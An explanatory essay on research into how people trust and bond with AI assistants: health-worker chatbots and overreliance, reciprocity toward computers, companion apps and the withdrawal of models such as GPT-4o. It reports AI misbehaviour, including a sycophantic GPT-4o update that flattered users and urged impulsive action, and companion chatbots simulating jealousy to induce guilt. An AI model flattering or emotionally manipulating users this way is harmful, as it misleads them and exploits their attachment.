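When ASHABot asked whether its answers were helpful, 96% of the replies were "yes". This is a good sign, but it doesn't show whether the ASHAs would have noticed a bad answer. Testing that requires including wrong answers and counting how many of them people accept. Wadhwa and colleagues define overreliance as the share of wrong answers that people accept, and calibrated trust as the share of right answers they accept minus overreliance. Someone who accepted every right answer and no wrong ones would score 100 points, and someone who accepted everything would score zero.

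Here is an invented example. Two versions of a health chatbot each give 100 right and 100 wrong answers.

| Invented example | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 90 | 80 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 60 | 30 |
| All answers accepted | 150 | 110 |
| Calibrated trust | 30 points | 50 points |

Users accept Version A's advice 40 more times than Version B's, but 30 of those extra acceptances are of wrong answers. Version A's users would act on twice as much bad advice as Version B's users, and on ten more pieces of good advice. Counting only acceptances would therefore make Version A look better, even though it is less safe.

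### The same advice in four voices

Wadhwa and colleagues used this measure with 61 ASHAs in rural Rajasthan, none of whom had used a chatbot based on a large language model. They made four versions of a WhatsApp chatbot with identical health content. For example, the neutral version said a baby should have the tuberculosis vaccine at birth or, failing that, within a year. The version based on what peers do said that 84% of ASHAs in the area follow this rule. The peer-story version attributed the advice to "Radhika, an ASHA in your area", whom the researchers had made up. The health-authority version carried the health department's emblem and cited its guidelines.

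Each ASHA first saw the four versions in two pairs and chose the one she preferred from each pair. She then read four exchanges and decided whether she would follow the advice. Two had clear answers, and the other two were ambiguous because the official answer was hard to carry out in a village. In one of the ambiguous exchanges, a mother wants to give birth in a health facility but her family objects. Half of all the answers were wrong. The counts in brackets follow from the percentages that Wadhwa and colleagues published.

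| Version | Preferred, out of 61 | Clear cases: right advice accepted | Clear cases: wrong advice accepted | Ambiguous cases: right advice accepted | Ambiguous cases: wrong advice accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer stories | 53 | 75% (9 of 12) | 90% (18 of 20) | 94% (15 of 16) | 100% (16 of 16) |
| What peers do | 36 | 87% (13 of 15) | 57% (8 of 14) | 71% (10 of 14) | 80% (12 of 15) |
| Neutral | 22 | 82% (9 of 11) | 56% (10 of 18) | 86% (12 of 14) | 53% (8 of 15) |
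| Health authority | 11 | 90% (19 of 21) | 9% (1 of 11) | 89% (16 of 18) | 7% (1 of 14) |

In clear and ambiguous cases together, the ASHAs accepted 34 of 36 wrong answers from the peer-story version and 2 of 25 from the health-authority version. The groups are small, but a gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. The ASHAs also accepted 24 of 28 right answers from the peer-story version and 35 of 39 from the health-authority version, so the official voice did not make them reject good advice.

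Wadhwa and colleagues also conclude that ambiguity made these effects stronger, but the evidence for this is thin. For the peer stories, the rise from 90% to 100% comes from two answers, and the ASHAs accepted one wrong answer from the official voice in each kind of case. Only the version based on what peers do became noticeably worse, and that result rests on about 15 wrong answers in each condition.

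The ASHAs judged still pictures of a chat. They could not ask a follow-up question, no patient was waiting, and the answers were wrong far more often than ASHABot's are. The experiment is good evidence that an assistant's voice affects whether people accept its advice at first sight, but it can't show how often ASHAs would pass on wrong advice in someone's home, or whether the effect would last through months of use.

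### Why the favourite did worst

ASHAs had good reasons to like the peer stories. Many of them ask another ASHA for help before a supervisor, who may be unkind and several kilometres away. One ASHA had entered 1,000 vials of vaccine instead of 100. When she asked her supervisor how to correct it, he scolded her in front of 15 colleagues, and she stopped asking about her mistakes. She thought she would learn faster from a chatbot that talked about other ASHAs who had made similar mistakes.

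The same familiarity made them less careful. When the answer was clear, the message felt like a colleague agreeing with them, and one ASHA described her response as "just a quick yes". When it wasn't clear, they treated the story as evidence. Trusting a colleague's story is usually sensible, because an experienced colleague knows which advice families will follow and has to face the people she misleads. Radhika never has to face them. Wadhwa and colleagues argue that the ASHAs were applying a good habit to a system that only imitates what makes the habit work. That seems right, and it is fairer to the ASHAs than calling them gullible.

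The ASHAs said the official voice slowed them down and reminded them of their training. The right answers came from the government's training course, so a false statement about the health department's guidelines contradicted something the ASHAs had learned. This may be a simpler explanation for part of the voice's success. A false story about a colleague is much harder to reject, because some ASHA may well have done what it describes. If this explanation is correct, the official voice protects people only on subjects they have already studied.

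ASHABot's deployment gives further reason for caution, because the government's name made ASHAs more willing to believe the bot. Its WhatsApp name, which translates as "a female friend of ASHAs", also gave it a friendly voice. Wadhwa and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches by telling a peer's story and then giving the official guideline. They haven't tested this with wrong answers, and it could be the most persuasive way to deliver them.

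### Other cues that create trust

A farmer can check some advice against the field. In *Kissan-Dost*, Ali, Khan and colleagues (2026) tested a chatbot of that name (Urdu for "farmer's friend") on two farms in Pakistan. Soil sensors measure moisture, acidity and nutrients. A language model combines the readings with weather forecasts and farming manuals, then sends advice on WhatsApp as text or a voice note. Two managers and three field workers took part, though one worker left midway. The participants largely ignored a dashboard showing the same measurements, but used the chatbot nearly every day.

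Farm managers and workers trusted the chatbot partly because its advice was specific, and also when it confirmed what they already thought. One manager was impressed that it had information from root depth, and a worker said that its knowledge of local planting times "made me trust it a little bit". Specific advice is often better, and the manager at one farm sensibly postponed watering after the chatbot reported that the soil was moist enough. But wrong advice can be just as specific. In one translated message, the chatbot suggested "lime or neem oil" to make soil less acidic. Lime does this, but neem oil is a pesticide and does not. The worker called the advice "solid and correct", though he never tried the treatment because he couldn't afford it. The mistake might be in the translation, but nobody in the study seems to have noticed it.

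Ali and colleagues report that over 90% of the chatbot's answers were correct in a separate test. The test used 99 invented questions, and other AI models marked the answers, so it is weak evidence about advice in a real field.

Adding features to an assistant may increase trust less than designers hope. In July 2026, Mao, Shi and colleagues showed 270 American Reddit users a post about COVID-19 vaccines with an AI assistant beside it (*How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, 2026). For some participants, the assistant only summarised the post, while for others it also tagged the topic and checked facts. Half of all participants also saw a short explanation of why the assistant had produced its output. People noticed the extra functions, but neither the functions nor the explanation reliably changed how intelligent or trustworthy they thought the assistant was.

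Mao and colleagues asked separately about the assistant's ability, its integrity and whether it had the user's interests in mind. People who saw it as more like a person rated its intentions more highly, but they did not rate its ability or integrity any higher once the researchers had controlled for how intelligent it seemed. This is a correlation from a single survey, which did not measure whether anyone acted on the assistant's output. Still, it may help to explain the ASHAs' choices. Amugongo and colleagues describe some African accounts of trust in which belief in someone's good will can be enough, without proof of competence. That can work between people who depend on one another, but a chatbot's friendly manner is no evidence that it will give the correct vaccination schedule.

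### Is a fallible answer better than none?

Wadhwa and colleagues consider overreliance worse than underreliance. An ASHA who accepts a wrong answer may give a child the wrong dose, while one who rejects a right answer can still fall back on her training, her colleagues and her supervisor. This argument is strong when she has good help to fall back on, but often she doesn't. The nurse-midwives in ASHABot's deployment were overworked and slow to reply, and they could be wrong too. One ASHA believed that women should take iron tablets at night after food, while the bot recommended taking them in the morning on an empty stomach. Her nurse-midwife agreed with her, but according to Ramjee and colleagues, the bot was right.

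Some questions would never have reached a supervisor. On a chaotic day, one ASHA mixed up the vaccines for two babies of different ages. She asked ASHABot, which replied that she could give the missed vaccines the following month. She was relieved, and said she would otherwise have gone back to the babies' homes repeatedly to make sure they were well. The answer saved her a great deal of worry, but if it was wrong, it also removed visits that might have revealed a problem.

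How much caution is worthwhile depends on how often the assistant is wrong. Suppose the invented Versions A and B each gave 1,000 answers, and 3% of them were wrong, as in ASHABot's pilot. Version B's users would accept 9 wrong answers, compared with 18 for Version A's, but they would also reject 97 more right ones. Version B would be the better choice only if accepting one wrong answer did more harm than rejecting about eleven right ones. If 15% of answers were wrong, that threshold would fall to about two. Even a threshold of eleven seems easy to exceed when the answer gives the dose of a medicine, but probably not when it lists vegetables that contain iron.

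For routine questions, ASHABot was probably better than waiting several days or not asking. This conclusion depends on its answers being accurate, since there is little evidence that the ASHAs could have spotted the bad ones. It is also provisional, because the study had no comparison group and did not measure anyone's health. Newer models may make fewer mistakes than GPT-4 did in 2024, but people who rarely see errors have less reason to look for them.

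The human side of ASHABot most needed improvement. The bot identified many questions it could not answer, but the nurse-midwives rarely settled them. Paying someone to answer such questions within the hour would probably help households more than any change to the chatbot's voice.

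## Why do people treat an assistant as a companion or relative and feel they owe it something?

It is easier to understand why the ASHAs liked a chatbot that sounded like a colleague than why someone would feel guilty about neglecting an assistant or think they had a duty to protect it. Part of the explanation is that people respond to computers in some of the ways they respond to each other. In the 1990s, Clifford Nass and other researchers at Stanford University repeated experiments on how people treat each other, with a computer in place of one of the people. Many of the original findings held. For example, people liked a computer more when it praised them, even when the praise was arbitrary.

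### Returning a computer's favour

People generally feel that they should return a favour. Fogg and Nass (1997), in *How Users Reciprocate to Computers*, tested whether this applies to machines. Participants first did a task with a computer's help. Some then had a chance to help the same computer, and others a different one, by comparing colours so that it could build a palette suited to human eyes. People who stayed with the computer that had helped them did more and better work for it, worked longer and felt happier. The data also suggested that people retaliate against unhelpful computers.

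The comparison with a different computer matters because someone who is just in a good mood after getting help should be equally generous to any machine. The result therefore suggests that people felt indebted to the particular computer that had helped them. A more mundane explanation is that changing computers interrupted people and made them less willing to work. The retaliation effect counts against this, since staying at the same desk shouldn't make anyone less helpful.

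Youngme Moon found a similar effect with personal disclosure in "Intimate Exchanges" (2000). A computer interviewed people about themselves, and for some of them it introduced its questions with facts about itself, for instance that it could run faster than most users needed and so rarely reached its full potential. These people gave more intimate answers. They seemed to follow the rule that people should answer one disclosure with another, even though the computer had disclosed nothing more personal than its processor speed.

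Nass thought that people do this automatically. Language and turn-taking had always come from other people, so they trigger habits that people learned with each other. On this view, people can be polite to a computer without believing that it has feelings, and most would deny that it has any.

The machines in these experiments could not hold a conversation, and the evidence from newer systems mostly addresses slightly different questions. Gerritsen, Gagnon and colleagues repeated parts of the reciprocity experiment in *I'd Like to Introduce You to My Desktop* (2012), but this was also before modern chatbots. Moon's result has better support from later work. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) cites studies in which people disclosed more to chatbots that expressed emotions of their own.

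*Exploring the Effects of Chatbot Anthropomorphism and Human Empathy* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment closer to Fogg and Nass's. Each of 244 people worked with a chatbot to label twenty pictures, in tasks such as telling cats from owls. A picture counted as a success only if both partners labelled it correctly. The chatbot got the first twelve right and the last eight wrong, then apologised and explained itself. People offered more comfort to versions that had a human identity or expressed emotion, and were more willing to help them. The analysis suggests that empathy accounts for at least part of the difference.

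This study doesn't test whether people return favours, and its chatbot followed a script. But it suggests a limit to the retaliation Fogg and Nass found. People might be expected to resent a partner that has just caused eight failures in a row, yet they can feel more sympathy for it if it seems human.

### Three reasons a chatbot seems to give something back

The Stanford computers had no history with their users, but a companion chatbot can talk to the same person every night for two years. Namvarpour and colleagues argue that three features, which they derived from Reddit posts about chatbots, make this feel like an exchange.

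The first, contingent communication, means that a reply fits what the user has just written and comes when the user needs it. One Reddit user valued getting support immediately instead of waiting for permission, an appointment or someone to be free.

Relational continuity is the sense of having a shared past. Roschelle's assistant gave her this when it mentioned that December is hard for her. Users often create much of this continuity themselves. One repeatedly reminded a character of things it kept forgetting. Another copied old conversations into a new account to continue with the same characters.

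Perceived subjectivity is the impression that an assistant is someone, with a character and perhaps feelings. It can depend on details as small as emojis and excited punctuation, which one user wanted back along with the rest of a familiar character.

The wording of a chatbot's replies affects this impression. Kim, Xie and Yang (*I am here for you*, 2025) showed 284 American adolescents aged 11 to 15, and their parents, two short conversations about a pupil whose group had ignored her ideas. In one, the chatbot said it cared and had "got your back". In the other, it gave similar advice but mentioned that AI doesn't experience feelings. The adolescents rated both on scales from 1 to 5.

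| Adolescents' average rating | "I care" style | "AI has no feelings" style |
|---|---|---|
| Human-like | 4.03 | 3.30 |
| Emotionally close | 3.62 | 2.83 |
| Trustworthy | 3.95 | 3.64 |
| Helpful | 4.29 | 3.88 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that the adolescents found both styles about equally helpful, although the gap in these averages is wider for helpfulness than for trust. The adolescents who preferred the caring style also reported more stress and anxiety, and worse relationships with family and friends. All the participants were reading someone else's conversation, so their ratings are first impressions. Even so, a chatbot that had just said it had no feelings scored above the middle of the scale for human-likeness, which suggests that such a disclaimer has limited effect.

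The three features probably have different effects. A user can be grateful for a good reply and fond of a shared history, but can feel guilty about hurting an assistant only if it seems to be someone who can be hurt. Fogg and Nass's participants returned favours to machines with no shared past and hardly any character, so simple reciprocity doesn't need all three features. The features may better explain why people feel something stronger than politeness towards a companion.

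Namvarpour and colleagues offer perceived reciprocity as a way of analysing these relationships and don't claim that it alone causes attachment. Nobody in their study used a chatbot with one feature removed. A good first test of a feature's effect would be to give two groups the same companion, with its memory switched off for one group.

### Guilt in the Reddit posts

Several of the users knew they were talking to a chatbot. One knew the chatbot wasn't real but still felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because doing so seemed to hurt it. Another reported that a character acted upset whenever the user mentioned going away for a while. Users could also grieve despite knowing what they were talking to. One described a character as dead after an update changed its personality.

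People can grow attached to an assistant they know isn't a person, just as they cry at films about characters they know are invented. Unlike a film, a chatbot can reply when someone says they are leaving, and its reply can make leaving feel like something done to another person. The user then has to decide how to respond.

Yet users also praised chatbots for demanding nothing. One described the chatbot as a therapist, friend and partner that never asked for anything in return. Another found that real people now had trouble meeting the standard it had set. It seems that users can turn to a chatbot for a rest from other people's needs and later find that it simulates needs of its own.

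Namvarpour and colleagues collected 895,600 posts from 260 Reddit communities but kept only the 5,608 that seemed relevant and likely to come from teenagers. A language model then picked out passages, and the researchers kept only those that matched the original text exactly. This left 17,053 quotations from 3,930 posts by 3,523 people.

This evidence can't show how common guilt is. People who post about their chatbot on Reddit are more likely than others to have something striking to report. The search also gave extra points to posts that combined attachment with distress, and the language model's instructions gave priority to dependence, loneliness and difficulty stopping. Those choices were sensible for a study of overreliance, but they mean that someone who chatted happily for a month and then lost interest would rarely appear in it.

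The users' ages are also guesses, which the language model inferred from clues such as exams, teachers and parents. In a check of 1,000 posts, about 95% of those it labelled as teenage fit the label, and it missed about a quarter of the posts that did. But nobody verified the users' ages, so a 19-year-old living at home and complaining about exams could easily have been included. Namvarpour and colleagues therefore call the posts "teen relevant". They also paraphrased the quotations they published to stop anyone searching for the users, so the exact wording isn't the users' own.

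The posts are good evidence that some people feel guilty towards a chatbot even though they know it is artificial. A few clear cases are enough to show this, and it hardly matters whether the posters were 16 or 19.

### Duty without belief

Manoli and colleagues interviewed people about their beliefs. One Replika user, a 40-year-old American woman whose disability had kept her at home for years, had thought about her "ethical obligations as a partner". Because she had a body and could do things in the world that her Replika couldn't, she saved a backup of its chats at least once a month. A 23-year-old German man doubted that ChatGPT was alive, but hesitated to delete the app because it would feel like "killing it".

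Most users, even heavy ones, do not firmly believe that a chatbot has a mind. In the accompanying survey, 28% of Replika users and 9% of ChatGPT users thought that AI is already sentient, meaning able to have good and bad experiences. Gratitude was much more common. On the same scale, ChatGPT users averaged 6.7 for gratitude towards the chatbot and 2.4 for love, while Replika users averaged 7.8 and 6.6. The two groups differed much more in love than in gratitude, so people can evidently feel thankful to an assistant without being attached to it.

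Manoli and colleagues explain this as a conflict between two states of mind. A conversation feels real while it is happening, and disbelief returns when the user stops to think. This explanation fits the German student's hesitation well, but it is less convincing for the backups, because someone who saves a file every month has had plenty of time to think.

She may have been taking an easy precaution in case her Replika did matter. Or she may have been looking after something precious to her, as people do with family photographs, and calling that a duty. A 33-year-old man felt obliged to treat ChatGPT well, but he didn't think he owed this to the chatbot. He said he did it for his own sake, because if he mistreated ChatGPT, he would eventually mistreat people.

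These people feel at least three kinds of obligation, whether or not they really owe an assistant something. Researchers who surveyed users only on whether they felt responsible for their chatbot would mix the three together.

Users can feel they owe an assistant something while keeping complete control over it. A 50-year-old woman in Slovenia had been discussing unconditional love with her Replika, and asked whether the right thing for it to do was to recommend that she delete the app. It replied that it wanted to go on holiday for a week or two. Heartbroken, she pleaded for forgiveness, then erased the conversation from its memory. It is odd to call the relationship mutual when she could do this, since people can't normally erase a quarrel from a human partner's memory.

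### Comforting a jealous chatbot

Simulated needs are easiest to see in romantic relationships. For *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026), Pang, Wang and colleagues interviewed 30 people who had romantic or similarly intimate relationships with AI companions, mostly young women recruited through the Chinese social media platform rednote. Ten also had a human partner.

At first, these users valued how little effort the relationship took. One said that with a person he had to appear positive and full of life, but he could show his AI partner his laziness and shortcomings. Two called the relationship a safe harbour.

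But many of the companions also simulated jealousy and insecurity. When one man talked about going out with close female friends, his companion went quiet and then wrote, "I hope you don't forget about me when you're having fun with others." He felt as if he were betraying her. Another companion complained that its user had a habit of abandoning things, and asked how long she would stay interested and whether she would replace it with a more advanced AI.

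Pang and colleagues describe the reassurance that follows as emotional work, a term for managing other people's feelings. The chatbot may have no feelings to manage, but the user still has to find the right words and spend an evening on them. She may also change her plans. If she stops mentioning her friends to avoid a scene, the chatbot has affected people who never talk to it. A company could exploit such guilt to keep her talking.

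The source of the jealousy is less clear. Pang and colleagues refer to the AI's "programmed insecurities", which suggests that companies put them there. Some may have, but language models were also trained on many love stories, in which jealous partners are common. Some users also ask for it. One woman modelled her companion on a jealous and controlling former boyfriend. Another based hers on a man who had rejected her, with an instruction that he didn't like her. When she asked whether she could be his girlfriend, he said no, and she felt rejected again. The interviews can't show how often each explanation is right, and each would need a different remedy.

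Not all users respond by comforting the chatbot. One woman said she often scolded hers over trifles and enjoyed its constant apologies. Those apologies don't oblige her to do anything, whereas a chatbot that complains of neglect is asking the user for something.

These users also complicate Nass's idea that people respond to machines without thinking, because they knowingly chose to play along. Pang and colleagues compare the relationships to games, in which players agree to take the rules seriously while they play. One woman knew that her companion was "just a server sitting somewhere", but said that the butterflies in her stomach were real. Another said that constantly analysing the algorithm would ruin the romance.

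Both explanations are probably right, but for different people or for the same person at different times. Thanking ChatGPT for a recipe looks like a habit, while keeping up a romance with a chatbot for two years takes some deliberate imagination. The guilt seems to fall in between, because the user chose to play along but didn't choose to feel bad when the chatbot complained, and may find it harder to stop than it was to start.

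The findings from these interviews may not generalise, because participants needed an ongoing relationship and at least ten posts or comments about it, which excluded people who had tried an AI partner and quietly given up. The researchers also belong to the same community as the participants. They think this made participants franker, and acknowledge that it may also have made their own interpretation kinder.

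### What does "family" add to "friend"?

Most of these users describe the assistant as a friend or partner, but some describe it as family, which is a stronger claim. People choose their friends and can let a friendship lapse, but they mostly don't choose their relatives, and they often feel bound to help a brother they don't much like. Family ties also create ties to other people. A mother's sister is an aunt, while a friend's friend may be a stranger. If an assistant were a relative in this sense, the rest of the family would have some relationship with it too, even if they didn't want one.

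The best figures come from the survey by Manoli and colleagues, who asked users to rank 16 roles their chatbot might have. The highest possible score is 16, and the average across all roles is 8.5. The positions in brackets follow from the published averages.

| Role | Replika users | ChatGPT users |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | 13.0 (1st) | 7.2 (11th) |
| Assistant | 10.0 (joint 4th) | 14.2 (1st) |
| Partner | 10.0 (joint 4th) | 2.7 (16th) |
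| Family member | 8.3 (10th) | 4.7 (14th) |

"Family member" came well below "friend" for both groups. Replika users' answers varied a good deal, so some probably ranked it high. The result also depends on whether spouses count as family. One man described himself as married to his Replika and was expecting a virtual child with her. If spouses are included, the bottom row understates how common talk of kinship is.

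Some of the Reddit users set up characters as parents, and one said that motherly characters made them feel cared for and happy. Another asked for a parent figure, but the chatbot kept turning the relationship sexual. This would be unwelcome from a friend, but from a parent it violates one of the strongest family prohibitions. A family role brings expectations about what must never happen, and the software did not reliably meet them.

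Anthropologists disagree about what makes people relatives. One account is based on descent, so a parent's mother is a grandmother whatever she is like, and an assistant can't be a relative. Another is based on what people do, so a woman who adopts and raises a child is the child's mother. An assistant could meet this second standard in part. Roschelle's Alexa did a parent's job by getting two girls to school on time for years. But parents are also held responsible for how their children turn out, and nobody holds a speaker responsible for that.

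Marshall Sahlins proposed a third account in *What Kinship Is—And Is Not* (2013). He argued that relatives take part in one another's existence, so one person's success, disgrace or death also happens, in a way, to the others. He called this "mutuality of being". The idea can cover kinship by birth or adoption, and it explains why a quarrel between siblings can hurt more than one between colleagues.

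The experience of one woman whom Pang and colleagues interviewed is a good test of these accounts. She had set up a chatbot to act as her late grandmother. At first it told her to go to bed early and what to eat, which she found a stereotype of an old person. Then one day she told it that she hoped her grandmother would always be healthy. She could not remember its exact reply, but she burst into tears while crossing the street because it felt as if her grandmother were really speaking.

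The chatbot had played the role of a grandmother from the start, with little effect. She was moved instead by a connection with someone whose life had been part of her own. This fits Sahlins's account better than the role-based one, but it doesn't make the chatbot a relative. The chatbot is closer to a photograph or a letter that brings a relative to mind, except that it can carry on the conversation.

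Sahlins's mutuality also seems one-sided at best in the other cases. A chatbot can become part of someone's life. One Reddit user noticed their personality moving towards the character they played in the app, and another sometimes couldn't remember whether an event had happened in a chat or offline. But it is hard to see how anything that happens to the user also happens to the chatbot. Of the 30 people Manoli and colleagues interviewed, 12 thought they helped their chatbot learn by talking to it. That may be true if the company trains its models on their chats, but the benefit then goes to a product with millions of users, so the user and the chatbot still share little of a life.

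The best reply to this argument is that it defines kinship too narrowly. Many peoples count ancestors, animals or places among their relatives without expecting them to behave as a cousin would. Jason Edward Lewis, Noelani Arista, Archer Pechawis and Suzanne Kite start from this wider view in the essay "Making Kin with the Machines" (2018). They draw on Hawaiian, Cree and Lakota thought to consider how people might bring AI into their circle of relationships, with respect and duties on both sides, instead of treating it as a tool or a slave.

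The essay is a serious challenge to the assumption that only humans can be kin. But it is a proposal about how people should build and treat AI, not evidence that anyone regards ChatGPT as a relative. In the traditions it draws on, kinship with beings other than humans comes with duties that whole communities recognise, and someone who makes a chatbot act motherly hasn't taken on any of them.

Other writers more readily assume that people will have AI relatives. Mahajan's *AI-Family Integration Index (AFII)* (2025) gives 13 countries a score out of 10 for their readiness for "AI as family", with Singapore highest at 9.6 and South Africa lowest at 4.8. The scores are based on policy documents and other published sources, so they don't show whether any families in Singapore call their assistant a relative.

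In nearly all the documented cases, one person privately gives a chatbot a family role, and no one else in the family has to accept it. A 32-year-old Replika user told Manoli and colleagues that he wouldn't feel comfortable telling his family and friends about the relationship, since "they would think I am crazy". None of the researchers interviewed the relatives. "Kin-like" fairly describes how some users feel, but there is hardly any evidence yet that whole families treat an assistant as a relative.

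### When feeling answerable helps

A sense of obligation can be useful. Many people go to the gym only because they have promised to meet a friend there. Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné (2026), in *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability*, tested whether a chatbot could create a similar sense of obligation.

In one study, researchers asked 517 employed adults, nearly all in Britain and the United States, to set three career goals for the coming month. One group just typed in their goals. A second group first spent at least 20 minutes answering written questions about their work and priorities. The third discussed the same topics with Leon, a career coach built on Anthropic's Claude, for about 22 minutes on average. Two weeks later, participants rated their progress on a scale from 1 to 7. The analysis covers the 323 who came back and passed the attention checks.

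Leon's group reported average progress of 3.45, compared with 3.02 for those who had no support, a modest but statistically significant difference (p = .016). The group with written questions reported 3.34, and its difference from Leon's group could easily be due to chance (p = .54). So most of the benefit may come from spending 20 minutes thinking about one's goals, which people can do with questions on paper.

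Straight after setting their goals, Leon's group reported feeling more accountable than either of the other groups. People who felt more accountable tended to report more progress later, by about a sixth of a point for each extra point of accountability. From these two links, Schimpf and colleagues estimated that accountability raised reported progress in Leon's group by 0.15 points compared with the group given written questions (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.31).

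This is weaker support than the paper's title suggests. The estimated effect through accountability comes from comparing two groups whose overall progress did not reliably differ. Progress did reliably differ between Leon's group and the group with no support, but the same analysis did not find a significant effect through accountability there. The researchers also measured accountability instead of varying it, and conscientious people may both feel more answerable and get more done, whatever they talk to. Leon's group also wrote much more specific goals, and progress towards "send the application by Friday" is easier to notice than progress towards "find a better job". Participants judged their own progress, and the study has not yet been peer reviewed.

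The more secure finding is that a single conversation with a program can make people feel somewhat answerable. This seems healthy here because the goals were their own. If Leon's users gave in to the feeling, they finished a job application, whereas a user who gives in to a companion that acts jealous stays at home to reassure it. The American woman who backed up her Replika's chats had experienced the helpful use of this feeling. She and her Replika had written a plan for her to leave the house more often, with the option of texting it if she needed help, and she found this very useful.

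A stricter experiment could compare two versions of Leon that both discuss people's goals and differ only in whether they promise to ask about those goals again. If the people who were promised a follow-up made more progress, that would be much better evidence that feeling answerable to a chatbot helps.

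## What happens when the company changes or withdraws the assistant?

The American woman who backed up her Replika's chats every month could save what they had written to each other, but not the software that produced the replies. Only the company has that software, and the company can change it or switch it off. Several companies have done so since 2023. Some users treated the change as an annoyance and others as a death. In August 2025, protests led OpenAI to bring back a model it had just removed.

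### Replika and Soulmate

In February 2023, Replika's maker, Luka, removed erotic roleplay from the app. Italy's data protection authority had just ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, partly because of the risk to children. The companions kept their names, faces and chat histories, but they now deflected advances they would have returned a week earlier. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) summarises a study by Ciriello, Hannon and colleagues in which many users described the change as their companion's death and felt betrayed by the company. In March, Luka restored the earlier version for users who had joined before February.

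The reaction is less surprising given how much these relationships meant to users. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) cites a Harvard Business School study in which Replika users were more satisfied with their companion than with their close friends, and more satisfied only with close family. About 37% called their Replika a partner.

The companion app Soulmate shut down in September 2023. Jaime Banks, who studied its users, found that how they coped depended on what they thought their companion was. According to Lai, people who thought their companion could move to another service tried to "reincarnate" it there, while those who felt it belonged to that particular app grieved for something they could not recover. Letting users export their chats would therefore help the first group a great deal but hardly help the second.

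### A personality that lasted less than a week

A company can also change an assistant's character while keeping its name. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began to release an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version flattered people and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI adjusted the model's instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

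OpenAI thinks several changes combined to cause the problem. One was an extra training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy. Before the release, a small group of users tried the new version and seemed to like it, but some of the company's expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy at that stage, and it went ahead with the release because of the users' response.

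So users can like a version that is bad for them, which matters when judging the later campaign to save GPT-4o. OpenAI also kept changing GPT-4o, making five major updates to its personality and helpfulness in the model's first year. The company did not announce the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

### GPT-4o's first removal

On 7 August 2025, GPT-5 became ChatGPT's default model and most users lost access to GPT-4o. In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) calculates from OpenAI's records that GPT-4o had been the default for 451 days. One student told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend".

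Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some of them had needed more time to move creative work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth. Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future retirement, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI to retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT next month* (2026).

In September, soon after restoring GPT-4o, OpenAI began to send sensitive parts of conversations to other models, even when the user had chosen GPT-4o. ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. The switching made little difference to people who used GPT-4o to write advertisements, but those who confided in it could now be moved to another model during the conversations that mattered most to them. OpenAI had a good reason to switch models, since a bad reply can do the most harm in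 those conversations.

### Withdrawals in 2026

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that its newer models had the improvements users had asked for, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Fortune (2026) estimated that this was about 100,000 people. The percentage understates GPT-4o's popularity among people who could use it, because it includes free users, who no longer had the option.

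OpenAI let business and education customers keep using GPT-4o inside their own custom assistants for longer, until 3 April, according to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

Developers can also connect their own software to a model through OpenAI's API. The API offered several versions of GPT-4o, and OpenAI retired them separately.

| GPT-4o version | Notice given | Shutdown date | Length of notice |
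|---|---|---|---|
| In ChatGPT | 29 January 2026 | 13 February 2026 | 15 days |
| API: chatgpt-4o-latest | 18 November 2025 | 17 February 2026 | 91 days |
| API: May 2024 version | 22 April 2026 | 23 October 2026 | 184 days |
| API: August and November 2024 versions | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 92 days |

These dates come from OpenAI's *Deprecations* and its ChatGPT announcements. Press reports have sometimes confused them. Only chatgpt-4o-latest was about to leave the API, but VentureBeat's headline, *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026*, suggests that the whole model was.

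But that was the version ChatGPT's users knew. Wu points out that OpenAI never released a permanent copy of it, so anyone who turned to the API after 17 February got a GPT-4o from 2024. In its January announcement, OpenAI had said there were no API changes "at this time". This was true of the new decision but easy to misread, because chatgpt-4o-latest was already due to be removed four days after GPT-4o left ChatGPT.

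Users kept their old conversations, but a newer model now continued them. In August 2025, a user whose assistant was called Rui had objected to this kind of substitution, saying, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." OpenAI named one of the replacements, GPT-5.1, as a model that GPT-4o's users had helped to shape, then retired it from ChatGPT on 11 March, about four months after its release.

Chinese companies withdrew companion features in the summer of 2026 because of new regulation. In July, the South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba were acting ahead of national rules on humanlike AI services, which took effect on 15 July (*ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom*). A company's promise of long notice is less reliable in such a case, because the government sets the deadline.

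### What the campaigners wanted

GPT-4o's defenders posted on X under the hashtag #keep4o. Lai analysed 1,482 English posts that 381 accounts published between 6 and 14 August 2025. Two researchers read and coded all of them. About 13% showed that the writer depended on GPT-4o for work, 27% showed emotional attachment and 6% showed both. Most posts (59%) fitted none of the study's ten categories.

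Lai then tested whether people who complained of losing a choice were more likely to protest about their rights. Software searched the posts for words and phrases associated with each. Of the posts that mentioned a loss of choice, 28% also used the language of rights, compared with 15% of the others. The two groups of posts did not differ reliably in how often they used language about grief or friendship.

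This result depends heavily on 31 posts with words such as "forced" or "imposed", of which 16 also mentioned rights. The 41 posts that described the loss of choice more mildly were no more likely than the rest to mention rights. A few accounts could have written many of the 31. Saying that a company forced a change on you is also close to complaining about your rights, so the test may partly have found the same complaint in different words. The paper's abstract calls the loss of choice a "key catalyst" for the protest, but the analysis can show only that the two kinds of language tend to appear together.

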